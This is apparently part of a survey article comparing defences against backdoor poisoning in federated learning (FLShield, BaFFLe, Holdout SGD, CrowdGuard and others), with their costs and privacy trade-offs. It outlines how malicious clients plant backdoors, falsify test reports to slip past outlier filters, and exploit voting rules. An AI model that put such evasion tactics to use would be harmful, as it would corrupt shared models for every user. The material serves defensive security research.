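FLShield's testers report how each blended model changes their loss on each class. Dishonest testers have more freedom with numbers than with yes-or-no answers, which is why Zhao and colleagues avoided numerical reports, but their lies are also easier to recognise. Kabir and colleagues treat each tester's full report as a point in space. The server fits an elliptical boundary around most of the points and discards any report outside it.

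A liar therefore has to lift a malicious blend into the top half of the ranking while keeping the false report close to the honest ones. Kabir and colleagues tested two attackers who knew the defence and could estimate what honest testers would report. One used an optimisation method to balance the two goals. The other started from the true figures and changed them as little as seemed necessary.

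When the attackers relabelled cars as trucks, FLShield removed every malicious update despite either kind of lie. Against the second attacker, FLShield without the filter removed only 10% of the malicious updates, and the final model recognised 15.7% of cars instead of 83.4%. The filter is therefore essential, but two other outlier detectors did equally well in its place.

The split pixel patch was harder to defend against, because malicious blends scored closer to honest ones and lying voters had less to falsify. Against the second attacker, the version that clusters updates removed 90% of malicious updates, down from 100%, but backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.73% to 2.47%. Performance was also slightly worse with ten testers than with 15 to 25.

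This filter needs an honest majority too. If most reports are false, the boundary forms around them and the server discards the honest ones. Kabir and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance as the share of malicious clients rose to 45% in a relabelling attack on Fashion-MNIST.

BaFFLe cannot use either method directly. A ballot with one verdict contains too little information to look unusual. Sorting such ballots into two clusters would separate the approvals from the objections, and keeping the larger cluster would be a simple majority vote, which Andreina and colleagues reject because honest clients with skewed data make too many mistakes. If voters reported the change in error for each class, the server would have more to compare, but the voters would lose some privacy.

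### Ranking updates

*Holdout SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020) prevents lying voters from rejecting every update. One random group of clients proposes updates, and another ranks them by their loss on its own data. Each voter selects the best fraction 1 − f of the proposals, where f is the assumed share of malicious clients. The server then averages the updates selected by a fraction of at least 1 − f of the voters.

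With ten proposals, ten voters and f = 0.3, each voter names seven proposals, and a proposal needs seven votes to pass. The voters cast 70 votes, an average of seven per proposal, so at least one proposal must pass, and lying voters cannot halt training as they can in BaFFLe. If three voters are malicious, a bad proposal still needs votes from four of the seven honest voters.

But a good proposal that the liars leave out needs all seven honest votes, and if the data is skewed, an honest voter may well prefer other proposals. Liars could therefore exclude clients with unusual data. The ranking also uses overall loss, which a careful backdoor barely changes. Azulay and colleagues report that the method works with a large number of clients if fewer than half are malicious, or fewer than a third in a version without a server.

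### Reputation and weighted votes

BaFFLe's server can identify who cast each vote, so it could keep a record and treat some clients as more reliable than others. This should work well against liars who object to everything, because an honest client with a false-alarm rate of 13.6% would object to five clean models in a row about once in 20,000 times, if its errors are independent.

A lying client that protects backdoors is much harder to identify. It can vote honestly on clean models for months and lie only when the attacker has sent a poisoned update. If the lie succeeds, the server accepts the model and has no reason to think the vote was wrong. Honest voters who objected then appear to have raised a false alarm, and a simple reputation score would count the objection against them.

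*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020) chooses voters by reputation. The clients whose updates score best in one round form the next committee. An honest majority on the first committee should keep malicious clients out of the second, and so on. The paper also considers attackers who behave well until they hold half the seats, and finds that they have a marked chance of success only if they make up more than half of all clients. This understates the risk for a committee of ten, where malicious clients who make up 20% of all clients win half the seats in 2.5% of random draws.

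The Chair–Varshney rule is a standard formula for weighting sensor reports when combining them. Applied to a voter with detection rate β and false-alarm rate α, it gives an objection a weight of ln(β/α) and an approval a weight of −ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)). A voter with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% gets weights of 2.2 and −2.2. One with rates of 50% and 13.6% gets 1.3 and −0.55, so its approval counts for little. The rule would suit skewed data, since a client with three pictures of cars should count for less than one with 143.

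According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the rule reduces to a simple majority if all sensors have the same symmetric error rates, but the rates are rarely known in practice. A federated server can estimate false alarm rates from rounds it thinks were clean, but it has no similar set of known attacks for estimating detection rates. A lying client could also vote honestly while the server measured both rates.

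Siren's server check avoids this reliance on votes, but it gives up secure aggregation.

### Choosing who belongs together

The make-up of a voting group also matters. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system where models vote on how to classify a picture, rather than clients voting on whether to accept a global model. The server divides the clients into groups, and each group trains its own model. When a user submits a picture, every model predicts a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

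This arrangement guarantees that m malicious clients can control at most m models, because each client belongs to only one group. A model that switches from the right class to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, since one class loses a vote and the other gains one. If 15 of 20 models predict "car" and three predict "truck", the lead is 12, so five malicious clients cannot change the answer and six can at most force a tie.

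The lead depends on how the server forms the groups. Nakada and colleagues gave each of 100 clients pictures from only two of ten classes, so there were five types of client. They estimated each client's type from its update after one pass of training, then put one client of each type in every group. With 50 handwritten digits per client, this grouping guaranteed at least 80% accuracy against five malicious clients, while random grouping guaranteed it against two. Grouping similar clients together gave 26.7% accuracy even without an attack, because no model learned to tell all the classes apart.

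Balanced groups did worse than random ones in some cases when 10 or 11 attackers were each in a different group. Ten attackers in separate groups controlled half of the 20 models. Random assignment put some attackers in the same group, so they controlled only 8.7 models on average. An attacker can also shape its first update to influence which group it joins.

BaFFLe's server could not sort its voters this way, because secure aggregation hides their individual updates. If it relied on what clients report about their data, a liar could claim to hold a rare kind. If only four of 100 clients hold a certain kind of data and the server always picks one client from that group, a liar who claims to belong to it would get that seat in a fifth of the rounds. That is twice as often as it would be picked in a random draw of ten clients.

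## What rejecting a round costs, and what voting does to privacy

When BaFFLe's voters reject a global model, the honest clients lose their work for that round, and the server still has not identified the client responsible.

Kabir and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which an attacker with a client in every round could infect the average every time, so that it always failed the vote and training never advanced. Andreina and colleagues settle for detection because a server that cannot see individual updates cannot stop a client from sending a poisoned one. Both arguments are sound, but how much the first matters in practice depends on how often a round is free of attackers.

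### How many rounds survive

Suppose that a fraction p of the clients is malicious, that ten clients contribute to each round, and that malicious clients attack whenever the server picks them. A round is free of attackers with probability of about

(1 − p)¹⁰

If the voters catch every attack and never raise a false alarm, the server accepts exactly these rounds.

More work is lost if the same clients test and train, because those that approve a model immediately start training it. If the vote rejects the model, their new updates build on a rejected model. The server would presumably have to discard those updates too, so each attack would waste two rounds.

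| Malicious clients | Rounds free of attackers | Rounds needed per accepted model, vote before training | Rounds needed per accepted model, vote while training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 35% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 11% | 9.3 | 18 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 165 | 330 |

At 1%, the operator would hardly notice the slowdown. At 10%, a model that needs 1,000 accepted rounds takes about 2,900 or 4,700 rounds in total. At 40%, training has effectively stopped, even though the attackers are not yet the majority that BaFFLe's security model rules out.

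Large rounds make this much worse. If one client in a thousand is malicious, only 37% of rounds with 1,000 clients have no malicious client, and Google has reported using thousands per round. Averaging over so many clients dilutes a poisoned update, but an attacker who only wants to block training can overcome this by sending enormous values in its update.

Few backdoor attackers would want to block training, though, since they need people to use the finished model. A saboteur could ruin an undefended model by sending random numbers, whereas the vote at least leaves the operator with the last good model. The more serious problem is that the attacker can keep trying. Rieger and colleagues object that a defence which never identifies the attackers has to work every time. At p = 10%, there are almost two attacked rounds for every clean one. If the vote misses 1% of the attacked rounds, about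 18 of every 1,000 accepted models contain a fresh backdoor.

Secure aggregation hides the updates but not who took part, so the server can still keep records of which clients were in accepted and rejected rounds. If one of 100 clients attacks every time it is picked, then after three rejections that client has been in all three rounds, and the chance that any honest client has too is only about 7%. Ten attackers would be harder to identify, but the server would still accept more than a third of an honest client's rounds and none of an attacker's. An attacker can make these records less reliable by attacking only occasionally or by registering new clients. Among millions of phones, hardly any client takes part often enough to build up a record.

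### What the server can do after a rejection

| Response | What it needs | What honest clients lose |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with newly drawn clients | A low share of attackers | The whole round |
| Repeat the sum in smaller groups | Clients that are still online, and sums over fewer updates | The work of the attacker's group |
| Go back several rounds | Stored models, and some idea of when the backdoor arrived | Every round since then |
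| Filter out suspect updates | A view of each update | The updates that the filter wrongly removes |
| Lift secrecy for the round | Consent, and proof that clients reveal what they originally sent | The privacy of their updates |

BaFFLe retries after rejecting a round. Rieger and colleagues also describe a server that repeats the training with a subset of the clients until it no longer finds a backdoor. If the server splits ten clients into two groups of five, a lone attacker spoils only one group, and the server can keep the other group's result. The server could continue splitting until it isolates the attacker, but the sum over one client is that client's update, so the server would see what the summing was meant to hide. The attacker could also send a clean update the second time, and then the round would succeed without revealing who the attacker was.

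A server has to go back further if it finds a backdoor late, or if it votes less often to save traffic. With 1% malicious clients, ten rounds in a row are free of attackers only 37% of the time. A server that voted every tenth round would therefore reject most of its models, and each rejection would cost ten rounds instead of one. (Some backdoors would fade before the vote, which makes the real loss smaller.)

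Filtering lets training continue even when attackers are present in every round. FedMAST, the server-side defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, drops suspect updates and averages the rest. If the whole round looks suspicious, it can switch to a rule such as the median, and it keeps the old model only if fewer than three updates remain. It also leaves suspicious rounds out of the history it uses to judge later ones. In a 200-round test against an attack built to evade it, backdoor accuracy was 1.5% and main-task accuracy was 92.3%. But the server must have access to every update and recognise clients across rounds by a stable pseudonym.

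Filters also waste honest work. Suppose a filter wrongly removes a quarter of the honest updates. Voting discards about the same share of rounds when 3% of the clients are malicious, so it would waste less honest work than the filter if attackers were rarer than that, and more if they were more common. A rejected round discards the work of ten randomly chosen clients, whereas a filter's errors are likely to fall mostly on clients with unusual data.

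Lifting secrecy only after a rejection would keep most rounds private, but a rejection doesn't prove an attack. A false alarm would expose ten honest clients, lying voters could cause such exposures on purpose, and a dishonest server could invent a rejection to see the updates. Clients would also have to prove that the update they reveal is the one they originally sent, because otherwise the attacker would reveal a harmless one.

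### What a vote gives away

Voting on the merged model leaves secure aggregation in place, but the votes depend on private data. A dishonest server could send one hospital a model that works normally except on X-rays of a rare disease. If the hospital objects, it probably has such X-rays. One vote is weak evidence because honest clients sometimes object to good models, but the server could repeat the test. To guard against this, Rieger and colleagues have clients check the server's software before they answer any request to test a model.

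BaFFLe's server needs only the number of objections, so the clients could also add up their votes through secure aggregation. This would reveal, for example, that six clients had objected, but not which ones. The system would need a safeguard against dishonest clients submitting a 5 instead of a 1, and the server could no longer track unreliable voters. In the version where the same clients test and train, an objecting client sends no update, which reveals its vote. To hide its vote, it would have to send a masked update of zeros.

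The history of accepted models also lets a client work out the combined update of every accepted round in the window, including rounds it took no part in, by subtracting each model from the next. In ordinary training, a client picked once in ten rounds sees only about one model in ten. Each combined update mixes the work of ten clients, and the server can see it even with secure aggregation, but BaFFLe reveals it to many more parties.

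More detailed reports reveal more about a client's data. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, clients have to disclose which classes they have many examples of. A FLShield tester with 20 blended models and ten classes returns up to 200 numbers, and if it leaves a class blank, the server can infer that it has few or no examples of that class.

### Showing one client's update to another

Testing updates before the merge creates a different risk, because the testers may be malicious too. A malicious tester can try to reconstruct a client's training data from its update using gradient inversion. The tester starts with random images, calculates the update they would produce, and adjusts the images until that update matches the real one.

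Zhao and colleagues add random noise to each batch's sub-model before any tester sees it. They want to prevent a tester from working out whether a particular client took part. For a batch of K updates, the sub-model is

w′ = w + (1/K) × [Σ Δᵢ / max(1, |Δᵢ|/S) + noise]

where w is the current global model and Δᵢ is client i's update. The division inside the sum shortens any update longer than S to exactly that length, so no client can stand out by more than S. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σS.

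Small batches make poisoned updates easier to spot, but they need more noise to protect privacy. The server divides the noise by the number of updates, so the same protection adds ten times as much noise to a batch of five as to an average over 50. Zhao and colleagues found that the noise did not significantly reduce accuracy when its variance was below 0.003, with S = 15.

That is very little noise. If 0.003 is σ², the more generous reading, the standard deviation is √0.003 × 15, or about 0.8. A single client can shift the sum by up to 15, which is about 18 standard deviations. A tester who knew all the other updates could therefore tell almost with certainty whether that client had taken part. Differential privacy, the standard that Zhao and colleagues apply, is supposed to hold even against such a tester, so the formal guarantee at this noise level offers almost no protection. The noise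 may still hinder real testers, who know much less.

FLShield relies on mixing clients' updates to protect privacy. Three quarters of the change in each blended model comes from other clients' updates, so a reconstruction should produce a jumble of many people's pictures. Kabir and colleagues tried a leading inversion attack on the blended models using CIFAR-10. The pictures it recovered were unrecognisable, even when the attacker knew the correct labels and some internal statistics of the network.

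This is good evidence that one attack fails, but it does not show that others would. A tester who receives all the blends has as many blends as there are updates, so a tester who also knew the proportions could solve a set of simultaneous equations for the individual updates. The proportions depend on angles and lengths that testers do not see but might be able to estimate. In the version that sorts updates into clusters, a client with very unusual data could end up alone in a cluster, and testers would then receive its update unblended.

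Noise and blending hide updates from other clients but not from the server, which prepares the models for testing. Zhao and colleagues assume the server is trusted. Kabir and colleagues also offer a version for a server that may try to inspect clients' updates. It uses secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.

### Trusted execution environments

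CrowdGuard hides the updates from the server as well. Each client loads its data into a trusted execution environment on its own machine. The server checks remotely that this environment is running the right program, and the clients check the server's environment in the same way. The environments exchange models in encrypted form. The clients' environments test one another's models and release only the verdicts, so the machines' owners never see the models.

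Unlike noise, this leaves the models unchanged, so it does not make the test less accurate, but it requires trust in the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such environments through side channels, for instance by observing how a program uses the processor's memory. Rieger and colleagues leave these attacks out of their security model, arguing that known attacks extract less than 100 bytes per second, which is negligible compared with the size of a model. Extracting a 10 MB model at that speed would take more than a day. But an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and an attacker who steals it could read the models in transit or pose as a genuine protected area. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this and point to defences, such as encryption routines that always take the same time to run.

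Every testing client also needs suitable hardware. Hospitals and companies can buy it, and many phones have it, but phone manufacturers restrict who may run programs on it. If only some clients can test, the operator has to choose testers from that group, which raises the risk of a malicious majority.

One of the main arguments for voting on the merged model, as BaFFLe does, is that it works even when nobody may look at individual updates. That argument is weaker if the server averages the updates inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware where a program can inspect and filter them without showing them to anyone. Google's newer keyboard system already uses such hardware for privacy, so an operator with a similar system could add a filter without giving up much secrecy.

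### Traffic and running time

Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe's model history is about 200 MB for each client selected in a round, assuming models of about 10 MB and a look-back window of 20. They expect compression to reduce this to 20 MB. A client takes part about twice in 20 rounds, so with compression it would download about 40 MB over those rounds.

They call this estimate conservative because a client that kept its old models would need only the newer ones. If the server picks each client with a probability of one in ten in each round, the average download is about nine models instead of 21. But a phone that the server picks once in several hundred rounds would need the whole history every time. Compression would shrink the history, but an operator could compress the ordinary model downloads as well, and the history would still be about 20 times as large as a single model.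 Lossy compression may also change some of the predictions that the clients count.

The history grows in proportion to the model. These estimates use the same window and the same tenfold compression:

| Model | Size | History per selected client | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe's image classifier | 10 MB | 200 MB | 20 MB |
| 100 million weights, 4 bytes each | 400 MB | 8 GB | 800 MB |
| 1 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 2 GB | 40 GB | 4 GB |
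| 7 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 14 GB | 280 GB | 28 GB |

The sizes in the last two rows are infeasible for phones and awkward even for hospitals. The history is far smaller if clients train only a small add-on to a large model they already have. A 20 MB add-on would need a 400 MB history, or 40 MB compressed.

CrowdGuard needs no history, but each client downloads every other client's model. With 20 clients and models of about the same size, each client again downloads roughly 200 MB. The batches of Zhao and colleagues are much smaller, at about 11 MB per tester for their CIFAR-10 network.

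Rieger and colleagues measured how long a CrowdGuard client takes to test 20 models. The times are in seconds.

| Step | Protected area of the processor | Same processor, unprotected | Graphics card, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the software | 0.1 | – | – |
| Transferring the models | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Running the pictures through them | 19.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Comparing the hidden layers | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
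| Total | 29.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |

The protection adds about 60% to the running time, which matters little to a hospital whose training takes much longer than the test. At the same speed, testing 1,000 models would take about 25 minutes. Memory could be a tighter limit. The test stores 94,218 numbers per picture, which at four bytes each is nearly 1 GB for a client's 2,560 pictures, unless the client processes them in batches. The researchers' server had 128 GB of protected memory.

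BaFFLe's own test should take only around two seconds on the same unprotected processor, because a client with 450 pictures and 22 models makes about a fifth as many predictions as a CrowdGuard client. A phone would take longer, but the downloads are clearly the bigger burden for BaFFLe.

### Is anyone using it?

There seems to be no public evidence of a deployed system in which clients can veto a global model. Google comes closest by having phones score models on local data. This shows that client-side testing is practical on ordinary devices, but the phones do not vote.

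CrowdGuard has come closest to wider use. When Rieger and colleagues published it, they were integrating their code into OpenFL, an open-source framework for federated learning, for use in real applications as well as research. The result was more modest. OpenFL's release notes list an example of how to use CrowdGuard, contributed by the Technical University of Darmstadt. Intel, where OpenFL originated, included the example under community research in its announcement of version 1.6.

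The example uses OpenFL's Workflow interface, which the OpenFL project page labels experimental. According to OpenFL's *Experimental Features*, such features are "not ready for production". The project page lists support for trusted execution environments under a different interface, TaskRunner. A hospital network that wanted both CrowdGuard's test and its privacy protection would therefore probably have to do some of the integration itself.
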